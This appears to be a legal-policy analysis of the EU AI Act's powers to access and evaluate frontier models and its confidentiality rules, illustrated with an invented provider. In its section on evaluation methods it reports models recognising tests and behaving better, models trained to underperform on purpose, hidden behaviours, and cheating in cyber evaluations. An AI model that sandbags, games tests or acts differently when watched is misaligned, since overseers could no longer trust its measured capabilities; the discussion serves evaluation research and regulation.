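The minimum technical requirements and the ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation both help the evaluators. They seem to be new, since neither PPC Land nor Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mentions them in describing the draft. The final text also replaces the draft's vague requirement to provide access in a "timely and effective manner" with a duty to meet the deadline in the decision.

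Uuk wanted an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards, because testing only the released version may hide what the model can do. The final text does not mention versions, but a provider that could produce a version without safeguards would struggle to withhold it. Internal access and employee-level access both seem to cover such a version, and the safeguards might count as a constraint on the evaluation.

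BSA's point about infrastructure remains unresolved. Providers often rent their computers from a cloud company and may have no contractual right to give officials access to them. Article 92 binds only the provider and its representative, so the Commission cannot send an access decision to the cloud company, and BSA's proposal for a separate procedure for cloud hosts was not adopted. The gap matters less for open-weight models, even though thousands of strangers may be running copies, because the Commission can download the weights and test them on its own machines. It would need a decision only for material the provider had not published, such as training code or earlier versions.

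BSA also warned that compulsory access to weights would set a precedent for governments with weaker security, a weaker rule of law or hostile intentions. Such governments may well demand access whatever the EU does, but they would find the demand easier to defend if they could cite a European law.

### Source code and locked doors

The Act is stricter about source code when national authorities supervise high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 74, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, does not set these conditions. Even when the Commission is checking compliance, it only has to show that the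 information it gathered was insufficient, and can then ask for the code without trying an API first.

For training data, however, national authorities have a more explicit power than the Commission. Article 74 gives them full access to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, where this is relevant and necessary for their tasks. Article 92 and the list in the procedural regulation do not mention data sets. The Commission would probably have to ask for them as "additional information" under Article 91, or argue that they count as an element of the model.

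An access decision under Article 92 can cover the infrastructure that hosts a model, and the provider might comply by inviting officials into a data centre. But the article does not let officials enter a provider's premises uninvited, seal a room or call the police. If the provider refuses to let them in, the Commission's remedy is a fine.

Other EU laws, on competition, large online platforms and foreign subsidies, let the Commission enter companies' premises unannounced. Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an unannounced inspection of the online marketplace Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under the foreign subsidies rules. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu did not comply with several requests for information and documents, including some about its IT systems, which suggests that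 inspectors on site still depend on people who know where to find things.

The main advantage of a surprise visit is that the company has no time to prepare. An access decision, by contrast, gives the provider days or weeks of notice, which a dishonest provider could use to put a better-behaved version of the model behind the Commission's API. Evaluators could guard against this by sending the same questions from an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers, but this would not work for a version the public cannot use.

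In July 2026, the EU's legislators gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises, but only when supervising AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or another in the same group, developed both. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is one example. National authorities supervise some exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain uses by police, border authorities and banks. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

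For the systems it supervises, the Office can now enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records in any form, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If someone obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the Office, using the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

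The amendment also lets the Office ask a company for information about an AI system through a "simple request", which the company may ignore. A model provider could easily have confused this with its August letter, which had the same title but required an answer.

The Office's powers over a single company thus depend, oddly, on whether the case concerns its model or a system built on it. The Office can demand the weights and source code in a case about OpenAI's model, but it cannot enter the company's premises. It can enter them in a case about ChatGPT, but if it treated ChatGPT as a high-risk system, it could see the source code only under the strict conditions of Article 74. Those conditions will matter little before December 2027, when the first of the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

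An inspection of an AI system has to serve the supervision of that system, and the Office must tell the company its subject and purpose. The Office might still try to use an inspection to learn about the underlying model. A system is hard to separate from its model, since much of what ChatGPT does, for example, depends on the model. The amendment also allows the Office to use what it collects for the purposes of the whole AI Act. But if officials came to ask about ChatGPT and spent the day on training logs, OpenAI would have good grounds to go to court. Inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, where an American or Chinese developer may have offices and staff but no copy of the weights.

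## What each level of access can show

In 2021, while the AI Act was still a draft, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

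At the time, outside evaluators of the leading closed models could usually do little more than enter text and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper and colleagues pointed out that such tests can reveal a flaw but cannot show that a model has none, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Evaluators with black-box access also have to test the model and its filters together. The paper called for white-box access, which means unrestricted use of the weights and internal calculations, and for access to training code, data and records. It surveyed earlier research, and some of the best experiments on what access adds came later.

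The Commission wants to know whether the model made by Boreal, the invented company, can break into a protected network unaided. This question is a good way to compare the levels of access. Developers ask much the same question about their own models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, after preliminary tests with all the access a developer has, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical".

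| Access | What it can show about break-ins | What it leaves open | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | What a customer can get the model to do | What the model could do without safeguards | Almost nothing new |
| API without safeguards, with reasoning visible | How well the model attacks when it does not refuse | Abilities that the evaluators failed to bring out | The model's reasoning and dangerous answers |
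| Fine-tuning | What a thief or skilled user could train it to do | What a better-funded attacker could add | Weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Activations and weights | Signs that the model recognises a test or is holding back | Often, what those signs mean | Details of the architecture, or the whole model if evaluators take a copy |
| Training code, logs and data | Whether the provider trained or tested the model for hacking | How well the finished model attacks | Training methods and the data mix |
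| Hosting infrastructure | Whether evaluators tested the model that customers use, and how easily someone could steal it | How well the model attacks | Security arrangements |

### Testing through an API

Through a public API, evaluators test the model with all its safeguards on, which can make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get around its refusals and obtain forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that Astra was also better at hacking, which an evaluator who only counted refusals would have missed. Astra's average success in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

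The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run cyber tests with the developers' filters switched off and with internet access, which a human attacker would have. In one exercise in 2026, the models took sustained action against real people and organisations. Removing safeguards reveals few business secrets, but it makes the test more dangerous.

Even without safeguards, a failed attempt proves little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, the chance that three attempts in a row would fail is

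0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

An evaluator with time for only three attempts would have had about an even chance of reporting that the model could not do it. In Boreal's case, the evaluators planned 50 attempts for each task. If the success rate were 2%, all 50 would fail 36% of the time, while an attacker who could try 500 times would almost certainly get in. The amount of computation also matters. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the capability it measured and the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve.

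A model may also pass a test without having the skill being tested. The network that GPT-5.5 broke into had no active defenders, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by reading the model's reasoning and the full record of its actions, which may show whether it refused, misunderstood the task, lacked a skill or took a shortcut. The reasoning is not completely reliable, because models' explanations of their decisions often differ from how the models actually made them.

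All this takes time, but outside evaluators have often had little of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, one of them AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

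### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators who rely on a model's outputs assume that it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption has become less safe, because many frontier models can often tell the difference. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In one case, Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal calculations and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but such signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations.

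The paper measures the effect as the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in use:

D = P(test) − P(use).

Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 5% of tests, and the regulator's limit is 10%. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, so that D is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, well over the limit. Repeating the same test would not reveal this, because it only estimates P(test) more precisely.

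If Boreal's model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is also much weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, especially for behaviour that it has reason to hide. Switching off the provider's logs hides the test from the provider but does not stop the model from detecting it, so these results remain weak evidence.

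It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model noted it was probably in a test and still took the hazardous action. The difference may also have another cause, for instance if the most obviously dangerous tasks made the model both suspicious and careful.

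A model's ability to recognize tests is also hard to measure. According to LASR Labs' *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the ranking of models by how well they spot tests can depend on which model produced the examples of ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of recognition the researchers measured.

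More realistic tests are a partial remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a test setting that none of the models tried could reliably tell from real use, but evaluators will probably have to repeat the work for each new generation of models.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning lets evaluators find out what a model could do after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Researchers there trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, imitating an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

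The version meant for release scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After retraining, the model scored above the human experts on that test, but it remained below OpenAI's o3, an older closed model, across the evaluations as a whole. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level below "Critical", in either field. This is much better evidence of a limit than a model's failure in an API test, because people with excellent tools had tried hard to exceed that limit. A regulator would need similar skills and money to reproduce the result.

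Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting with techniques that need deeper access to a model. They took a small open model that correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and tried to remove this knowledge with eight methods. The method that did best overall at suppressing the knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities reduced correct answers to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompting techniques raised this only to 28%, so an evaluator who could only prompt the model through an API would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best technique that changed the model itself raised it to 66%.

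The deeper techniques also gave a cautious estimate of how well attack prompts would work, so they are useful for models that the public can reach only through an API. They can indicate a weakness before anyone has found the prompt that exploits it.

A further experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether evaluators can tell when a model is underperforming on purpose. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide some of their abilities, and the other had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work without retraining the models, the second team had classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three others. When it could retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

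Retraining was more useful than this poor score suggests, because training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This hardly matters if the Commission wants to know how dangerous Boreal's model could become, but it matters a great deal if the Commission wants to accuse Boreal of training the model to fail. The result may also be optimistic, since a model that had developed a tendency to underperform on its own might be harder to retrain than one that researchers had set up to do so.

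### Reading activations and weights

Activations are the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. Evaluators can sometimes use them to find evidence that a model lacks a behaviour or ability, which outputs alone can rarely provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of flattering users by adapting to their politics. If nobody can tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably does not adapt its answers in this way. There is no comparably simple check for the ability to break into a network, which combines many skills.

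Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, wanted the Code of Practice to endorse this kind of access, and compared testing without it to doing biology without a microscope. The best evidence against them is in *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI agent then investigated them with different tools. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool for generating varied prompts raised this to 58%. No tool for reading or altering activations did as well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

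The tools for looking inside a model are probably less useful today than their supporters hoped, but *AuditBench* does not show that they are useless. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, and the agent often failed to make good use of evidence the tools found. In the experiment on underperforming models, an activation-based detector correctly flagged one of them but also raised false alarms. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box methods on a closed model, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller, open ones.

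A copy of the weights also lets the Commission test the model independently. It could run the model on its own machines for as long as it liked, and the provider could neither watch the tests nor replace the model halfway through. This independence helps with every kind of test, but sharing the weights exposes the provider's most valuable secret.

### Code, records and machines

Training records are an unreliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that its biology results were in line with those of o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. A regulator reading the data records might have expected a clear difference.

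The records are more useful for interpreting tests and checking the provider's account. They can show that the test questions were in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless. Boreal's logs might also reveal an earlier hacking test on a version without safeguards, although the company had said it never ran one. Access to training code also saves time, because evaluators fine-tuning a model can use settings that the developer may have spent months working out.

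Examining the hosting infrastructure can show whether the evaluators tested the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file. If even one weight differs, the fingerprint will almost certainly differ. Evaluators could use it to compare the file they tested with the one that serves customers, provided they could trust the machine that did the calculation.

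Inspecting the servers could also show how easily someone could steal the model. That would affect how worried the Commission should be about Boreal's hacking ability, but it would not change the assessment of the ability itself.

### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators and match them to the standards in the Code of Practice. The basic level includes a view of the model's reasoning and versions without safeguards. The middle level adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The deepest level adds full use of activations and detailed information about training data, and gives evaluators more than 20 business days. These levels are the researchers' own reading of the Code and do not bind the Commission when it orders access for itself. Tlaie, a co-author, worked for Pour Demain, which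 campaigns for stronger supervision.

Each level of access yields more evidence and exposes more secrets, but the two do not increase at the same rate. Token probabilities make measurements more precise, but they can also reveal the model's size and parts of its architecture. Fine-tuning shows how to defeat the safeguards, and detailed access to activations may let someone reconstruct some of the weights. For the question about break-ins, evaluators gain the most by removing safeguards and retraining the model, both of which they can do while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Reading activations exposes more secrets and has so far added less evidence. The European Commission's procedural regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so on present evidence a demand to retrain the model is easier to justify than a demand for a copy of the weights.

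Some researchers would usually give auditors less access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and asks when auditors need more. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system really behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. In *AuditBench*, good prompting outperformed tools that examine a model's internals, which strengthens the case for black-box testing.

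API testing can answer many of a regulator's questions, such as whether customers can get dangerous help from a model, whether its filters work as the provider says, and whether the provider's published scores are roughly correct. It can also prove that a model has a dangerous ability, if evaluators get enough time and computation and a version without safeguards. It is much weaker at showing that an ability is absent or what a thief could do with the weights. It cannot show how the provider trained the model or protects it.

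The Commission could therefore start with API access and seek deeper access only if the results don't answer its question, though the law does not require that order. If Boreal's model breaks into the test network, the Commission does not need the weights. If the model fails, the evaluators still have to find out whether it lacks the ability or they have not yet elicited it. Retraining the model is currently the best way to tell.

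## The duty to keep business secrets confidential

The more closely the Commission examines a model, the more information it obtains that the developer's competitors would like to have. The AI Act protects this information by restricting what officials may do with it. The Act does not let a provider withhold information from the Commission just because it is a business secret.

Most of the restrictions are in Article 78 of the AI Act. The July 2026 amendments left that article unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

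### What Article 78 requires

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI systems, and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products. It also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. That phrase should cover the scientific panel, the national officials on the AI Board and any laboratory the Commission hires.

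All of them must keep what they obtain in their work confidential, so as to protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The list names source code but not model weights. This hardly matters, because unpublished weights are plainly confidential business information.

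Some of these interests belong to people other than the provider. If evaluators test a model from Boreal, the invented company, publishing their questions would spoil the next test, even though the questions are not Boreal's secret. A full record of how the model broke into a network could help criminals, so officials may have to withhold it even if Boreal agrees to its publication.

Paragraph 2 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, to protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. It sets no deadline for deletion. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, and could argue that it needs its evidence for that long. Keeping a test report for that period is reasonable, but keeping a copy of the weights is harder to justify. The Commission might, however,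 want to rerun a test whose result the provider disputes.

Paragraph 2 limits requests to data that the authorities strictly need to assess "the risk posed by AI systems" and to use their powers. This wording fits models poorly because a model on its own is not an AI system. The Commission might argue that the limit therefore does not apply to models. A provider might argue, more boldly, that data about a model alone can never be necessary for assessing a system.

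Neither argument is convincing. The authorities' powers under the Act include powers over models, and the duties to protect and delete data cover everything they obtain. In the procedural regulation, the European Commission also applies paragraph 2, with the necessary changes, to outside experts who evaluate models, so it could hardly claim that its own staff are exempt. The mention of AI systems looks like loose drafting, and a court would probably read the paragraph as covering models too.

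Articles 53(7) and 55(3) remove most of the doubt about whether Article 78 protects documentation. They require that information obtained under those articles, "including trade secrets", be treated in line with Article 78. This covers a model's technical documentation and the incident reports that providers of models with systemic risk must send. Articles 91 and 92 have no such clause, so protection for answers to the Commission's further questions, and for whatever evaluators see inside a model, depends on the general wording of Article 78(1), which is broad enough to cover both.

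Article 78(3) mostly concerns the police, border authorities and asylum authorities. When one of them is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only staff of the supervising authority with the right security clearance may see it. Article 78 has no such rule for the weights of a frontier model, even though their theft could do far more harm. The Commission's access decision determines in each case whether the weights stay with the provider.

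Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If evaluators found that Boreal's model could break into hospital networks, the confidentiality duty would not stop the Commission from warning national authorities. Paragraph 5 allows information to be shared with regulators outside the EU.

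According to *Recital 167*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the purpose of confidentiality is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. The recital lists much the same interests as Article 78, and neither mentions any right of the provider to withhold information.

### Why secrecy is no reason to refuse

The rest of the Act supports the same reading. Article 91 requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and Article 92 similarly requires it to give access, both without an exception for secrets.

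The legislators did write such an exception into Article 53(1)(b). Providers must inform the companies that build on their models, but "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property and trade secrets. Boreal can rely on this to withhold part of its training method from a customer, but not from the Commission. The duty on officials to protect source code and trade secrets would also have been pointless if providers could withhold both from the Commission.

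Article 1 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies to reveal trade secrets to public authorities so that those authorities can do their work.

The European Court of Justice's competition case *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) is a good test of this reading. SEP, a joint company of the four Dutch public electricity generators, had signed a gas contract with Statoil of Norway. Its earlier gas contracts had all been with Gasunie, which had a de facto monopoly in the Netherlands. The Dutch state owned half of Gasunie, and the economics minister had to approve fundamental decisions on its sales policy. When the Commission demanded the Statoil contract, SEP refused because it feared that the Commission would send a copy to the Dutch government, and that the people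 who set Gasunie's policy would then learn a competitor's terms.

SEP lost and had to give the Commission the contract, but the European Court of Justice held that this did not entitle the Commission to pass it on. Before sending the contract to the Dutch authorities over SEP's objection, the Commission had to adopt a reasoned decision and give SEP the chance to challenge that decision in court. SEP could rely on its business secrets in that challenge, but not in the case about giving the contract to the Commission.

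The answer would probably be the same under the AI Act, which also combines a duty to supply information with a duty to protect it. Boreal would have to give the Commission its training recipe, but could later object to any plan to send it to a national ministry.

Secrecy can still help a provider indirectly. Boreal could argue that the Commission does not strictly need a copy of the weights, and the more harm a leak would do, the more that argument should count.

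The SEP judgment also leaves some room for a company to object on security grounds. The judges decided that the order to produce the contract was not disproportionate, because the feared harm would come only from a later transfer that SEP could challenge. If the Commission had nowhere safe to keep a copy of Boreal's weights, the handover itself would create the danger, and Boreal could argue that demanding a copy was disproportionate. The argument would apply only to handing over a copy, so Boreal could not use it to refuse evaluators all access to the model.

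### What counts as a business secret

A company cannot turn a document into a business secret by stamping it "confidential". The Court of First Instance's *Pergan Hilfsstoffe für industrielle Prozesse GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007) sets out a three-part test, which it takes partly from *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (T-198/03), a case about the published version of a cartel decision. Officials must protect information if:

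- only a limited number of people know it
- disclosing it could seriously harm the person who supplied it, or somebody else
- the interest at stake deserves protection, once a court has weighed it against the public interest in EU institutions working as openly as possible.

A training-data recipe easily qualifies as a business secret. Suppose Boreal's recipe lists its data sources, the share of each and the filters applied, and only thirty engineers have seen it. A competitor who obtained it could skip months of experiments, and Boreal has a legitimate interest in protecting the results of expensive research. Boreal's public summary of its training content may already reveal the main sources, but not the exact shares or filters.

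If part of the recipe showed that Boreal had broken the law, that part would probably get less protection. In *Pergan*, the Court of First Instance repeated that a company fined for a competition offence has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of the offence. If the Commission fined Boreal for ignoring copyright holders who had reserved their rights, it could probably publish the list of works Boreal used without the proportions.

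A published benchmark score fails the first part of the test. If Boreal states on its website that its model solves 81% of a standard set of programming problems, anyone can know it. Even if Boreal had not published the score, a customer might measure it through the API. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, lists studying or testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways to learn a trade secret.

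An unpublished safety result is harder to classify. Suppose that, according to a confidential report, Boreal's model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks without its safeguards. Few people know the figure, and Boreal might lose customers if it were published. But a competitor would learn very little from it, and the public has a strong interest in knowing it. A court might well allow the Commission to publish the figure. It would be less likely to allow publication of the detailed records of the successful attacks, because they could seriously harm third parties.

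The Trade Secrets Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), covers only secrets with commercial value. Professional secrecy also covers other confidential information, so it could cover a plan of the locks and cameras at Boreal's data centre even if the plan had no commercial value.

If the Commission decides that a text contains no secrets and may be published, the company can challenge that decision in court, as the European Court of Justice's *Annual Report 2006* explains in discussing *Bank Austria*. The company may also need an urgent order to prevent publication before the court rules. Pergan, a German chemical company, objected to what a cartel decision said about it but did not ask for such an order, so the Commission put the text online while the case was pending. Pergan won three years later, but a victory that late would do little to help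 a company whose training recipe was already on the internet.

### Professional secrecy, misconduct and leaks

Article 78 builds on an older duty in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties. Article 339 forbids EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after officials leave, which matters for the AI Office because its technical staff could easily move to AI companies.

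Article 339 of the treaty binds members of the institutions, members of committees, officials and other EU staff. An outside expert hired for one evaluation might not belong to any of these groups, so the procedural regulation expressly requires such experts to comply with the article.

Article 78 protects trade secrets except in "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Under that article, courts must dismiss a claim against somebody who disclosed a secret while exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, including freedom of the press, or who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Workers who tell their representatives what those representatives need to know have similar protection, as do people who act to protect a legitimate interest that the law recognises.

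An engineer at Boreal might use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to send in the log of a safety test that the company had denied running. If she did so to protect the public, Boreal should lose a trade secret claim against her. An official who gave the same log to a newspaper would have a much weaker defence. The exception appears only in the part of Article 78 that concerns business information, not in Article 339. It also would not excuse releasing details that endangered public security.

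If a secret leaks from the Commission, the provider can claim damages under Article 340 TFEU, which makes the EU liable for harm that its institutions and staff cause in the course of their duties. The provider has to prove that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the provider, and that the breach directly caused actual damage.

Claims for compensation over the Commission's breaches of confidentiality can succeed. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence against his employer. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that allowed it to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission's conduct unlawful but awarded Adams compensation for only half of his losses, because he had been careless too.

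Causation would probably be the hardest part for a model provider to prove. If a competitor started using Boreal's training recipe, the leak could have come from the Commission, a former engineer or a break-in at Boreal. Logs of the evaluators' access would be some of the best evidence, but the Commission may have ordered Boreal to switch them off. Boreal could ask the court to hold this against the Commission, but the court might refuse.

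If hackers caused the leak, Boreal would also have to show that the Commission's security fell seriously short of "adequate and effective". If criminals used a stolen model to attack people, the victims would have an even weaker claim against the EU, because the Commission's mistake would have led to their loss only through the actions of the thief and the attacker.

### Who else may see the material

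The Commission is not the only authority that can hold a provider's secrets, and it may share what it has.

| Who may receive it | What they may receive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National supervisors | A model's technical documentation, and confidential information from the Commission | Article 78 binds them |
| National bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents about certain high-risk AI systems, through the national supervisor | They need the documents for their mandate, and Article 78 applies |
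| Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information from the Commission or a member state | The exchange is necessary, respects international and trade agreements, and rests on an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |
| Members of the public | Documents that the Commission holds | No exception in the EU's rules on access to documents applies |

After a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office must also tell the AI Board, and through it the national governments, about any measure it takes under Articles 91 to 94, including requests for information. It does not have to attach the provider's answers.

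Confidentiality duties work less well when the recipient has its own interest in the information. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2007)185* (2007), part of a review of public access to documents, notes that passing on a business secret can be harmful even if the public never sees it. In *SEP*, the European Court of Justice rejected the lower court's view that the Dutch authorities' duty of secrecy was enough protection. It had said in an earlier judgment that the law does not require national authorities to suffer "acute amnesia". Officials who had lawfully read the Statoil contract could keep it secret, but they could not be made to forget it when they helped to set Gasunie's policy.

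A government that owned part of an AI developer, or was paying for a national model, would be in much the same position as the Dutch state. If the Commission wanted to send such a government Boreal's training recipe, Boreal should object and ask for a reasoned decision that it could challenge in court. The court based this safeguard on a general principle of EU law, so it very likely applies under the AI Act too.

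The AI Office has a milder form of the same problem because it also promotes European AI. One official might both read an American company's training records and advise on support for European developers. Article 78 forbids that official to disclose the records but does not expressly forbid using what is in them to inform that advice. However, the duty to delete data once its purpose has ended suggests that officials should not use it for anything else. Giving the two jobs to separate teams would protect companies better than a promise from officials not to use what they have learned.

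Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators. They must have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality, so a general promise to cooperate on AI safety would not be enough. The Act does not say what level is adequate or who decides. The recipient must also be a regulatory authority. This may exclude some of the bodies that know most about frontier models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not regulate developers.

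Article 78(5) does not require anyone to ask the provider, or even inform it, before sharing its secrets with a regulator outside the EU. By analogy with *SEP*, Boreal could claim the right to a decision it can challenge before that happens. Its case would be stronger than SEP's in one respect, because an EU court can order a national authority to comply with EU law but has no such power over a foreign regulator. Providers would be right to worry about the weakest arrangement any member state concludes, since a national authority may already hold their technical documentation.

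### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask for a document that an EU institution holds, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman. If a document comes from a company, the Commission consults the company first, unless it is already clear whether to release the document.

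The Commission must refuse a request for a document if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the applicant should get the rest.

The Commission cannot refuse access to a whole file just because it is large. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), an Austrian consumer association had asked for the file on a bank cartel and received nothing. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission should in principle have examined the documents individually. In later cases, however, the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that documents in certain types of investigation file, including cartel files, should not be disclosed.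 The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption for its AI investigations, at least while they were under way.

So a journalist who asked for the Commission's evaluation of Boreal's model would probably receive little or nothing. This is a serious objection to the arrangement, because the people exposed to a dangerous model would not know what the Commission had found, and outside researchers could not check whether its tests were any good. A provider could also describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive, and a cautious official might find it easier to agree than to argue.

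The law protects business secrets, but a safety finding need not contain any. The Commission could publish what it tested, the main result and what it asked the provider to change, while leaving out the training method and the attack records. In *Pergan*, the Court of First Instance said that EU institutions can generally publish the acts they adopt unless EU law, particularly professional secrecy, prevents it. There is a precedent for such disclosure in medicine. In 2020 the Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical trial reports were confidential, and upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release one after the drug's maker had failed to show specific harm.

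This is a good answer about what the Commission is allowed to do, but it leaves open whether the Commission will do it. Since July 2026 the AI Office has had to publish its non-compliance decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including the names of the parties. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results of a model evaluation. The public does get a list of models with systemic risk, but even there the Commission must respect trade secrets. A duty to publish a short summary of every evaluation would meet most of the objection and place little burden on providers.

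The AI Office would need to write such summaries with some care. Pergan won because the Commission had named it as a cartel participant after dropping the case against it, which left the company no proper way to clear its name in court. The AI Office could face the same problem if it published an accusation against Boreal and then took no action. A plain report of test results would be safer.

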